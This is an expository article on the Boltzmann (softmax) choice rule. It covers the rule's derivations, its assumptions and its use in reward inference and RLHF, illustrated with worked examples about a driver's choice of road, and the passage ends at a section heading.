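# Boltzmann (softmax) models of decision-making under uncertainty: assumptions, interpretations and known failure modes

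## What is the Boltzmann choice rule?

The Boltzmann choice rule is a formula for the probability that an agent picks each of the options open to it. Better options get higher probabilities and worse options get lower ones, but every option keeps some chance. Its other names are the softmax rule and the logit rule. Economists use it to predict how people will travel to work, psychologists use it to describe imperfect choices, and researchers in artificial intelligence use it to work out from people's behaviour what they want. The formula is:

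P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent picks option a, and the reward r(a) is a number for how good that option is for the agent. The exponential function exp(x) raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power x. Its value is always positive, so every option has a nonzero probability. The sum in the denominator runs over every option b in the choice set, which is the set of options the agent is assumed to choose from. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors options with higher reward.

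Suppose a driver has three roads home. Road A has a reward of 3, road B a reward of 2 and road C a reward of 0. With β = 1 the three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. So she takes the best road about seven evenings in ten and the worst about one evening in 28. Other values of β give other mixtures:

| | Road A (reward 3) | Road B (reward 2) | Road C (reward 0) |
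|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| β = 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| β = 3 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0 the rewards drop out of the formula and she chooses at random. As β grows without limit she ends up on road A every time. Physicists would call β an inverse temperature, since high temperatures go with disorder. (Usage is loose, though: *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the name "temperature" to β itself.)

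The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, multiplied by β. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(β(3 − 2)), which is about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 20 to 1 at β = 3. Adding 100 to all three rewards would not change the probabilities. Rewards of 30, 20 and 0 with β = 0.1 produce exactly the same probabilities as rewards of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices can reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until somebody fixes the scale. Comparing β between agents also requires a common unit of reward, so an agent with β = 3 isn't automatically "more rational" than one with β = 1.

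### Single options, actions and whole trajectories

Most behaviour is a sequence of choices, and the standard way to describe such a sequence is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. It usually also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as one drive home.

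To apply the rule to actions, modellers replace the reward r(a) with a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues from there. The probability of the action is then proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Pitis describes this policy as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. To apply the rule to trajectories, modellers treat each complete trajectory as one option and use its total reward. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) does this in studying how to model people who work alongside robots.

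These are not equivalent, because of the words "carries on from there". Suppose that our driver first reaches a fork. The left turn leads straight home, with a reward of 3. The right turn leads to a junction where roads A, B and C begin, with their rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Let β be 1 and ignore discounting. How likely is she to turn right?

One common version uses optimal Q-values, which assume perfect choices after the first one. The right turn is then worth 3, the same as the left, and her chance of turning right is 0.50. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how different kinds of bias affect reward inference, uses a simulated planner that averages over its own later choices instead of assuming the best one. Under this version, she foresees that she will sometimes end up on B or C, so the right turn is worth only 0.705 × 3 + 0.260 × 2 = 2.64, and her chance of turning right falls to 0.41.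 If the rule is applied to whole trajectories, she chooses among four routes home, with rewards of 3, 3, 2 and 0. Three of them go right, with a combined probability of 0.59.

The prediction moves from 0.41 to 0.59 even though the rewards and β stay the same. The trajectory version favors the right turn because more routes lie that way, even though the best road on the right is no better than the best on the left. The rule for actions that Pitis defends also gives 0.59 here, because it adds a bonus for the choice left open at a junction. The bonus equals the entropy of that choice, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Papers call all of these agents "Boltzmann-rational", so readers have to check which quantity is in the exponential.

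### Predicting choices and inferring rewards

The Boltzmann choice rule predicts choices from known rewards. For example, a transport planner with estimates of how much commuters value the car, the bus and the subway can use the formula to predict the share who will take each.

The Boltzmann rule can be used in reverse to estimate reward from observed choices. This is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the choices are sequences of actions. Any such inference needs an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a behavioural model. The Boltzmann rule is one of the most common behavioural models. An observer who adopts it can use Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability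 beforehand times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis.

Suppose the observer knows that road C is worth 0 to the driver but doesn't know whether she prefers A or B. Under one hypothesis, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. Under the other, these values are swapped. The observer gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and takes β to be 1. The driver then takes road B. She would do this with probability 0.260 if she preferred A and 0.705 if she preferred B, so the probability that she prefers B rises from 0.5 to 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.260) = 0.731. A second evening on B would raise it to 0.881, while an evening on A instead would return it to 0.5.

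How much the observer learns from one evening's choice depends heavily on β. With β = 3, the same choice moves the probability to 0.953, and with β = 0 it doesn't move the probability at all. When β is very large, each choice becomes a hard constraint, and the observer discards every hypothesis on which some other option would have been better (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*). An observer who overestimates β will therefore infer too much from a single evening.

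Jeon and colleagues also show that this inference can apply widely, because much behaviour can be interpreted as a choice. A person who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it continue. The robot can compare the trajectory that stops with the one it was about to complete, and infer that the person prefers the first. A person who demonstrates a task has in effect chosen one trajectory out of all those she could have shown. Nobody observes this choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can make the inference wrong.

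### Where the names come from

In 1868 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found that, for a gas in thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. The Boltzmann choice rule has the same form, with reward in place of negative energy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the origin of the term "Boltzmann rationality" and describes the rule as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning.

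The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about the odds between options, not from physics. Train (2003), in *Logit*, a chapter of a textbook on choice models, credits him with the original derivation and calls logit by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice among separate alternatives. The economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, made it a practical tool for econometrics with his 1974 "conditional logit". The name "softmax" came later, from neural networks. For choices between two options, the rule is also called the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a special case of the same distribution. If road C were shut, the Bradley–Terry probability that our driver takes A over B would be 0.731 at β = 1.

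The Boltzmann rule is used in many fields. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work that applies it to how people bet, how they attend to adverts and how the brain makes decisions. Pitis adds several uses in machine learning, including training language models on human feedback, where people judge which of two answers is better and a Bradley–Terry model turns their judgements into rewards.

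These fields use the same formula but disagree about what the randomness represents. The Nobel committee's background paper, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts the psychological interpretation, in which each person's choice is random, with McFadden's, in which each person takes the option that is best for them and the probabilities express what the analyst doesn't know about the people and the options. The probability of 0.260 for road B could therefore mean that an individual driver chooses B at random with that probability, or that about a quarter of the drivers who look the same to the analyst prefer B. In the second case, the drivers who take road B have made no mistake.

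### Four reasons for a bad choice

Now suppose that the driver takes road C, the one with a reward of 0. Why would she do that?

She may have taken C because she wants something else. Perhaps it runs along the coast and she likes the view, in which case the rewards of 3, 2 and 0 don't match her preferences. She may believe something false, such as that an accident has closed A and B. She may have reasoned too little, choosing C because it looks quickest at the first junction without thinking ahead to the traffic further on. Or she may have meant to take A and missed the turn.

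An observer who wants to help her needs to know whether she chose the coast road because she likes the coast or because she thinks the other roads are shut. The observer should leave her alone if she likes the coast, but if she is wrong about the other roads, she would want to be told.

The Boltzmann rule represents what the driver wants with r and her slips with β. It has no separate term for her beliefs or for how much she thinks. Beliefs could enter through the Q-values, which are expectations, but a standard optimal Q-value uses the true probabilities of what happens next, not the driver's own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a related separation. It uses β to represent an inability to optimise and adds a second quantity, the agent's current estimate of its rewards, which may start out wrong and approaches the truth as the agent learns. In that model, an agent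 with a very high β can still choose badly if its estimate is wrong, because it chooses the actions that look best under that estimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people misjudge high and low probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and respond to the framing of a question. Many of the problems people face are also too hard for anyone to solve optimally. Unlike random slips, errors of this sort recur in the same direction.

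If the driver's rewards for roads A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 and β is 1, the probability that she takes road C five evenings in a row is about one in 19 million. If her rewards are 0, 2 and 3, it is about one in six. An observer who sees her do this, and who initially thought the first set of rewards a thousand times more likely than the second, would now think the second more than three thousand times more likely. Setting β to 0, so that she chooses at random, explains her choices much less well, because it gives them a probability of only one in 243. The observer therefore concludes that she prefers road C. If she actually believes that A and B are shut, this conclusion is false, and each further evening on C will make the observer more confident in it.

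## What does the rule assume about an agent that errs?

The observer did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly concluded that the driver prefers road C, because the Boltzmann rule allows for only one kind of error. The rule's two standard derivations show which kind. One starts from a condition on choice probabilities and makes no psychological assumptions. The other starts from an agent who always chooses the option that looks best, but to whom the options look slightly different each time.

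### Luce's axiom

Luce's condition, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. If our driver takes road A 2.7 times as often as road B when all three roads are open, she must also do so when road C is shut. Luce also required each option to have some chance of being chosen over any other.

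These two requirements are enough to produce a formula. Take road C as a yardstick. Let v(A) be the odds of A against C when only those two roads are open, let v(B) be the odds of B against C, and set v(C) to 1. The odds stay the same when all three roads are open, so P(A) = v(A)P(C) and P(B) = v(B)P(C). The three probabilities add up to 1, which makes P(C) equal to 1 / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C)). The same steps work for any number of options and give:

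P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

For our driver, v is 20.1 for road A, 7.4 for road B and 1 for road C. Yellott (1977) points out in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that choices determine these values only up to a common factor. Dividing all three by B's value gives 2.7, 1 and 0.14 and leaves every probability the same.

Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so we can always write v(a) as exp(α(a)). This changes only the scale and adds no assumption about the agent. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) states Luce's theorem in this form, where α(a) is whatever number fits the choices. The Boltzmann rule adds the claim that α(a) equals βr(a), so that how often the agent picks an option measures how good the option is for her.

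That claim goes beyond Luce's axiom, which allows other links between reward and choice. Suppose a driver chooses between roads A and B, with rewards of 3 and 2, in proportion to those rewards, so she takes A three times in five. If she treats other roads in the same way, her odds satisfy the axiom. Adding 100 to both rewards changes her odds to 103 to 102, so she takes each road about half the time. Under the Boltzmann rule the extra 100 makes no difference, because exp(β(r + 100)) = exp(100β) × exp(βr). The factor exp(100β) multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels.

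Conversely, if the odds depend only on the difference in reward, and a bigger difference always means higher odds, then v must be an exponential function of reward. A modeller who sets a road's reward to minus its travel time therefore assumes that saving five minutes affects the odds as much on a two-hour drive as on a ten-minute one.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that the exponent need not measure reward. They keep Luce's axiom but drop the requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen, which they consider too strict because it can force an agent to choose clearly worse options. In their model, the agent first keeps only the options that are best according to some preference, then picks among them with Luce's formula. The exponents therefore only break ties, and they may reflect past experience or mental associations.

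A driver finds roads A and B equally good and road C worse. She never takes C, and out of habit she takes A on 73% of evenings. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would infer that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, although the two roads are equally good to her. No finite reward for C would fit her never taking it.

### Reward plus noise

The second derivation goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that a person picks the option with the largest total at that moment. Economists call these random utility models. Suppose the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, so the probability that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). An agent who maximises reward plus this noise then follows the Boltzmann rule exactly.

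Yellott gives a short proof, which he credits to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, and it turns the choice into a race. Write ε for the noise. If ε has this Gumbel distribution, then exp(−βε) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a clock that rings at random, on average once an hour. Picking the option with the largest r + ε is the same as picking the one with the smallest exp(−βε) / exp(βr), and dividing a waiting time by exp(βr) makes the clock ring exp(βr) times as often. So our driver has three clocks, which ring on average 20.1, 7.4 and 1 times an hour, and she takes the road whose clock rings first. With λ(a) = exp(βr(a)) as the rate for option a, the probability that its clock rings first is:

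P(a) = ∫ λ(a) exp(−y Σ λ(b)) dy = λ(a) / Σ λ(b)

The integral runs over every time y from 0 upwards at which clock a might ring while all the others are still silent. For road A the result is 20.1 / 28.5 = 0.705, as before.

In this derivation, β determines the size of the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward. At β = 1, the noise on each road is therefore typically larger than the difference of 1 between A and B. At β = 3, the standard deviation falls to 0.43.

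McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports his own earlier proof that independent noise with the same distribution for every option produces Luce's formula only if that distribution is Gumbel (which he calls "Weibull"). Yellott shows that other distributions give exactly the same probabilities if people only ever compare two options at a time, but that only Gumbel noise does once they also choose among three. Data made up entirely of pairwise comparisons, such as most human feedback on language models, therefore can't show whether the noise is Gumbel.

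Yellott also offers a reason for singling out this distribution. Suppose a person can have one drink, and the table holds either a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk, or ten identical cups or glasses of each. It seems reasonable that she is equally likely to end up with coffee in both cases. Among models with independent noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. (Adding copies of just one of the drinks is a harder case, and the rule handles it badly.)

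Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present random utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann rule. Strictly speaking, the Boltzmann rule is one of them.

### Slips or unseen influences?

The noise term is compatible with both competing views of what the randomness represents. It may be a mistake by the driver or an influence that the observer can't see, such as a parcel she has to collect on road B. In the second case, r is only the part of her reward that the observer has measured.

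McFadden notes that a person who draws new utilities before each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utilities, each of whom chooses once. A survey that records one choice per person therefore can't distinguish drivers whose utilities change from drivers whose tastes differ, but a survey that records two choices per person can. If 100 drivers each draw new utilities every evening, about 57 will take the same road two evenings running, whereas all 100 will if their tastes differ but never change.

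Even this test can't always distinguish a slip from a deliberate choice. If the driver has to collect a parcel on Monday but not on Tuesday, her routes will show the same pattern as a slip. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from any record of the roads taken, and would have to ask her whether she regrets her choice.

The name "rationality parameter" suits β only if the noise consists of slips, because β then describes the driver. If the noise comes from influences the observer can't see, β describes the observer's ignorance, and an observer who kept a record of parcels would estimate a higher β for the same drivers.

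The second reading also requires the unseen influences to be unrelated across options. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) states Luce's axiom for people with given characteristics, because a mixed crowd can violate the axiom even if everyone in it obeys it. Suppose half the drivers have v values of 8, 1 and 1 for roads A, B and C, and the other half have 1, 1 and 8. When only A and B are open, the crowd takes A 2.3 times as often as B. When C opens, this rises to 4.5 times, because most of the drivers who prefer C switch to it, and they had been splitting evenly between A and B.

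### What normal noise would change

Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed, which gives the probit model. For choices between two options, probit and softmax are very hard to tell apart. Yellott recounts that Luce published a table in 1959 showing how close their predictions are. If the normal noise has the same standard deviation as the Gumbel noise at β = 1, our driver picks A over B with probability 0.709 under probit and 0.731 under softmax, and A over C with probability 0.951 under probit and 0.953 under softmax.

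Gumbel and normal noise give very different probabilities for large mistakes. If a road is worse than A by 10, the driver prefers it to A about once in 22,000 choices with Gumbel noise and about once in 57 million with normal noise. Under the normal model, an observer who sees her take that road therefore has much stronger grounds for revising his view of her rewards. The noise distribution hardly affects predictions of everyday choices, but it can matter a great deal in reward inference, where a single strange choice may carry most of the information.

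Normal noise also breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives once there are three or more options, but this alone doesn't make the model more realistic. McFadden points out that probit with independent noise shares the main weakness of Luce's model, because it also ignores how similar the options are. Correlating the noise on similar options removes this weakness, but the probabilities then have no simple formula. In 1976 McFadden considered them impractical to calculate for more than four options.

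### The assumptions, with a test for each

An observer who uses the rule to infer rewards makes at least six assumptions.

1. The agent knows the true rewards. Noise can shift how good road A looks on a given evening, but it pushes every road up or down in the same random way. With optimal Q-values, as in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, she must also know where each turn leads and how best to continue. Test: give the driver accurate information about all three roads and see whether her choices change.

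2. Error depends only on differences in reward, however hard the options are to compare. Two roads that differ by 1 get the same odds whether the driver can read the faster one off a sign or has to work it out from a map and a list of roadworks. Test: keep the rewards the same, make them harder to work out, and see whether her error rate rises.

3. Errors are independent over time. The driver draws fresh noise every evening, so a mistake on Monday doesn't make the same mistake more likely on Tuesday. Test: check whether the probability of road C on the evening after she took it is still 0.035.

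4. One β holds across situations. The driver is as consistent in the dark, in a hurry or on an unfamiliar street as she is on a quiet Sunday. Test: estimate β separately for two kinds of situation, with rewards on the same scale, and compare the results.

5. Every option has a positive probability. No road is so bad that the driver would never take it. Test: watch for long enough and see whether the worst option turns up, since our driver at β = 1 has less than one chance in 1,000 of avoiding road C for 200 evenings.

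6. The observer knows the choice set. In the experiments McFadden describes this is easy, because the experimenter presents the options. Outside a laboratory, the observer has to guess which roads the driver even considered. Test: ask her.

Some of these tests need far more data than others. Over 100 evenings our driver takes road C three or four times, so any estimate of how often she repeats that mistake will be very rough.

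### Letting β vary

Researchers have most often tried to relax the assumption of a single β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations of learning from demonstrations of a task, comparisons between options, and emergency stops of a robot. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule with various values of β, and the learner either fitted β, knew it, or assumed it was 1. Overestimating β made reward inference worse, because a high β makes the learner overconfident, while underestimating it did much less damage. Since the simulated people followed the rule, these results show the effect of a wrong β when all the other assumptions hold.

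*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* lets β depend on the state, so that a driver can be careful at a well-lit junction and careless at a dark one. In terms of rewards instead of costs, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β(s)r(s)), where the sum runs over the states along the way. As with a single β, choices reveal only the product, here β(s)r(s). If a driver seems indifferent at a dark junction, data on her alone can't show whether she is careless there or has little at stake.

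The proposed solution is to observe several people who share the same rewards but are careless in different places. An experimenter can make the shared rewards plausible by giving everyone the same task. But if every state has its own free β and reward, halving the reward in one state and doubling everyone's β there leaves all the predictions unchanged. Both quantities must therefore also depend on a limited set of features of the state. The method recovered the parameters fairly well in a small grid world with simulated agents built on the model itself. Most of the planned experiments, including those with human data, never took place.

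Applying β(s) to whole trajectories can also make the model predict a preference between equally good options. Suppose a driver has two routes home, each with a total reward of −2, and β is 1 on the lit route and 0.5 on the dark one, where she drives worse. The exponents are −2 and −1, so the model predicts that she takes the dark route 73% of the time. If both rewards were +2, it would predict that she takes the lit route 73% of the time. Applying β(s) to the choice at each junction avoids this, because all the options at a junction then share the same β.

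Even in that form, a state-dependent β repairs only part of the model. It drops the assumption of a single β, and it can reflect difficulty where the state shows that a choice is hard. The model still assumes that the driver knows the true rewards, that her errors are independent given the state, that every road has a nonzero probability, and that the observer knows the choice set. It also cannot represent her false belief that A and B are shut, because no nonnegative β makes C more likely than A.

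*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β from one human judgement to the next to address cognitive bias in the comparisons that train language models. In a well-known example of such bias, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model with a fixed β treats such answers as random noise, although most people make the same mistake.

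In Horter and colleagues' method, a language model estimates the probability D that the answer a person chose reflects a bias. The method then assigns the comparison β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))), where θ is the value of D at which β is one half and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, D = 0.1 gives β = 0.98, and D = 0.9 gives β = 0.02. Horter and colleagues report that models trained with this adjustment preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained without it, even when three in four labels favored the biased answer. They constructed these labels from two sets of test questions, so the result doesn't yet show how well the method works on real annotators' judgements.

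Success depends on how well the language model detects bias. If three people choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer, the learned reward favors the correct answer only if its β is more than three times the β for the biased answer. Because β depends on which answer the person chose, it no longer describes how anyone chooses. Suppose the correct answer is better by 2. With the values above, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the correct answer and 0.49 that the same person prefers the biased one, which add up to 1.37 instead of 1. β is better understood here as a weight on evidence, as Horter and colleagues suggest. Since that weight lies between 0 and 1, it can make the learner ignore a biased judgement, but it can't make the judgement count in favor of the other answer.

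## What do the maximum-entropy and target-reward interpretations say?

Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise are both claims about how an agent chooses. The Boltzmann rule can also be derived from the position of an observer who knows only how well the driver does on average and wants a prediction that assumes nothing more. Related derivations start from an agent for whom choosing carefully takes effort. For a single choice among options that look alike beforehand, all these derivations lead to the same formula. The meaning of β differs between them, and this affects their predictions once the options change.

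### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. A driver who takes road A every evening has an entropy of 0. If she takes each of her three roads equally often, her entropy is log 3, or 1.099 nats, the highest possible for three options. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, her probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 give an entropy of 0.714 nats.

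In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should assume the highest-entropy distribution that fits them, because any other choice would build in information he doesn't have. An observer who knows only that the driver has three roads to choose from should give each a probability of one third.

### From an average to the rule

Jeon and colleagues apply this principle to human choices. A perfect chooser would always get the best available reward, r_max. They suppose that a real person gets r_max − ε on average, where ε is her expected error. The observer then looks for the distribution P with the highest entropy that satisfies two constraints:

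Σ P(a) = 1 and Σ P(a)r(a) = r_max − ε

The standard way to maximise something under constraints is to use Lagrange multipliers, which add each constraint to the objective with a weight of its own. Here the weights are μ and β:

L = −Σ P(a) log P(a) + β(Σ P(a)r(a) − r_max + ε) + μ(Σ P(a) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(a) is zero:

−log P(a) − 1 + βr(a) + μ = 0

Solving for P(a) gives exp(βr(a)) × exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every option, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, it equals 1 / Σ exp(βr(b)). The result is the Boltzmann rule. This solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

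In this derivation, the target reward determines β, so β isn't a free parameter. β is also the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the target rises.

Suppose the observer knows that the driver's average reward is 2.635, so that ε is 0.365. Many patterns of driving have this average, including these three:

| | Road A (reward 3) | Road B (reward 2) | Road C (reward 0) | Entropy (nats) |
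|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B | 0.635 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.714 |
| Only A and C | 0.878 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.370 |

The remaining patterns lie between the top and bottom rows. To keep the same average, she has to spend two more evenings in a hundred on road A and three fewer on B for every extra evening on C. As she spends more evenings on C, entropy rises until the pattern matches the Boltzmann probabilities, then falls.

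Expected reward always rises with β (unless all the rewards are equal), so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. As ε approaches 0, β grows without limit. Choosing at random gives the driver an error of 1.333, which corresponds to β = 0. Larger errors need a negative β, meaning that she favors the worse roads, and at the maximum error of 3 she would always take road C. (Jeon and colleagues print the formula for the maximum error with its sign reversed.)

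*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* states the constraint more loosely, requiring only that the expected cost be approximately the lowest possible. If the expected cost had to be exactly the lowest possible, the agent could take only the lowest-cost trajectories. All of the randomness therefore comes from allowing the expected cost to exceed the minimum, and ε specifies by how much.

### Ignorance or a taste for variety?

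This derivation doesn't require the driver to choose at random. She may have a good reason for every turn. The entropy measures the observer's uncertainty about her choices, which is high because he knows so little about her.

The same formula also describes a driver who wants variety for its own sake. Suppose she maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for entropy:

Σ P(a)r(a) + (1/β)H

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lists an objective of this kind among those a planner might have. With β = 1, always taking road A scores 3, because it has no entropy. The Boltzmann probabilities achieve the best possible score, 2.635 + 0.714 = 3.349, where the first term is expected reward and the second is entropy. This driver gives up 0.365 of expected reward in exchange for 0.714 of entropy.

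Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, draw a similar distinction between estimation and action. Maximising entropy for a given expected reward is a principle for an observer making an estimate, while maximising expected reward under a limit on entropy is a principle for an agent choosing an action. They interpret the limit as a bound on how much information the agent can process, so their agent isn't looking for variety either, and would take the best road every time if she could.

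Since the interpretations give the same probabilities, we can't tell from records of this one choice which is right. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the driver's behalf. Suppose a self-driving car takes over her commute. If she was making mistakes, the car should take road A every evening, which raises her average from 2.635 to 3. If she likes variety, doing so lowers her score from 3.349 to 3.

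The rule's exponential form comes from treating the person's average reward as the known fact. Jeon and colleagues write that the rule models a satisficing person, one who settles for good enough, "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions" about her choice, but that is true only once the observer has decided which fact about her to treat as known. If he knows that she takes road A on 70.5% of evenings but doesn't know her average reward, the highest-entropy distribution splits the remaining evenings equally between B and C, at 14.7% each, even though B is much better than C. An observer therefore needs some reason to think that her average reward is the fact he has.

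### Is this satisficing?

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. A satisficer searches until she finds an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. Jeon and colleagues treat r_max − ε as the threshold for good enough and conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent.

This conclusion is too strong, because a satisficer applies her threshold to each option, while the derivation fixes only the average reward. Suppose our driver accepts any road with a reward of at least 2 and checks the roads in random order. She takes A on half her evenings, B on the other half, and never C, so her average reward is 2.5. A Boltzmann driver with the same average has a β of about 0.75 and takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.634, 0.299 and 0.067, so about one evening in 15 she takes the road that the satisficer always rejects.

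The two drivers also respond differently to changes in reward. If road A's reward rises from 3 to 10, the satisficer keeps choosing as before, because B is still good enough. The Boltzmann driver, with β still at 0.75, takes A on 99.7% of evenings.

A satisficer doesn't have to choose randomly. If she always checks road B first, she takes it every evening and gets an average reward of 2. The Boltzmann rule with the same average reward has a β of 0.23 and predicts that she takes road A more often than B, with probabilities of 0.436 and 0.346.

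Jeon and colleagues show only that every possible average error corresponds to one value of β. A satisficer and a Boltzmann agent can have the same average error and otherwise behave very differently. The target, r_max − ε, is also an odd threshold for a satisficer, because setting it requires knowing the best reward, and a satisficer stops searching before she finds out what that is.

### A fixed target or a fixed β?

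As long as the options and their rewards stay the same, it makes no difference whether the observer holds β or ε fixed. When the options change, he has to decide. Suppose ten more roads open, each with a reward of 0:

| | β | ε | Road A | Road B | All zero-reward roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three roads | 1 | 0.365 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| Thirteen roads, same β | 1 | 1.050 | 0.522 | 0.192 | 0.286 |
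| Thirteen roads, same target | 1.60 | 0.365 | 0.774 | 0.156 | 0.070 |

If β stays at 1, the driver's average error almost triples, because she takes each new bad road on a small share of evenings. β has to rise to about 1.6 for her to meet the same target as before.

Fixing the target also violates Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the choice set changes, the odds of A over B remain 2.7 to 1 if β is fixed but rise to 5.0 to 1 if the target is fixed, although neither road has changed. An agent with a fixed target still follows the Boltzmann formula within each choice set.

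Whether a fixed β or a fixed target is more realistic depends on why she makes mistakes. If she misjudges roads by about the same amount however many there are, β should stay fixed. If she takes more care whenever her results get worse, a fixed target is more realistic. An experimenter could test which applies by adding several poor options and checking whether the odds between the good ones change.

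Jeon and colleagues set the target relative to the best reward, which also matters. Suppose the driver instead aims for an average reward of exactly 2.635, and a new road opens with a reward of 5. To keep her average at 2.635, she has to choose almost at random, with a β of about 0.04. Her probability of taking road C, the worst road, rises from 0.035 to 0.22 because a better road has opened. With a relative target, her average would rise along with the best reward.

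An observer who infers rewards must also decide whether to hold β or ε constant when comparing hypotheses about them. Suppose one hypothesis is that the three roads are worth 30, 20 and 0. With β fixed at 1, the driver would take road B less than once in 20,000 evenings, so seeing her take it once would nearly rule out this hypothesis. With ε fixed at 0.365, she would take road B on 3.6% of evenings, so the same observation would be weak evidence against it.

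### Matching features instead of rewards

The target-reward derivation starts from known rewards, but in reward inference the observer is trying to find them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy to learn a reward function from demonstrations, with constraints on the features of a trajectory instead of its reward. A feature is anything the observer can measure, such as the length of a drive in minutes or the number of left turns.

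The observer requires the expected value of each feature to equal its average in the demonstrations. Among all the distributions over trajectories that meet this requirement, he then picks the one with the highest entropy. The derivation works as before, but with one multiplier θ for each feature f:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ θ_k f_k(ξ))

Here ξ is a trajectory, and the sum runs over the features. The sum takes the place of βr in the Boltzmann rule, so the observer can interpret the multipliers as the weights of a reward function. (This form assumes that the driver's actions fully determine her trajectory; chance events complicate it.)

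Suppose roads A, B and C take 20, 30 and 50 minutes, and the observer knows only that the driver's average journey lasts 23.65 minutes. The highest-entropy distribution with this average gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and θ is −0.1 per minute. The observer concludes that each minute lowers the driver's reward by 0.1, which would make A better than B by 1 and better than C by 3. These differences match those between the original rewards of 3, 2 and 0, but as before, he has estimated only the product of β and the reward weight.

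Matching features is useful for building a machine that imitates the driver. If her true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, her expected reward depends only on their expected values. A machine that matches those values therefore earns the same expected reward as she does, even if the observer never learns the right weights.

The "if" matters because the observer chooses the features. Suppose road C runs along the coast and the driver likes the view. She takes C on half her evenings and divides the other half between A and B in the usual ratio of 2.7 to 1. Her average journey now lasts 36.3 minutes, longer than the 33.3 minutes she would average by choosing at random. An observer who records only journey times concludes that she mildly enjoys long drives, with a weight of +0.02 per minute. If he also records whether a road is on the coast, he finds a weight of −0.1 per minute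 and a value of 3.3 for the coast. With journey time as the only feature, maximum entropy gave him the least committal distribution, but he still drew a false conclusion about her tastes.

### Paying to depart from a default

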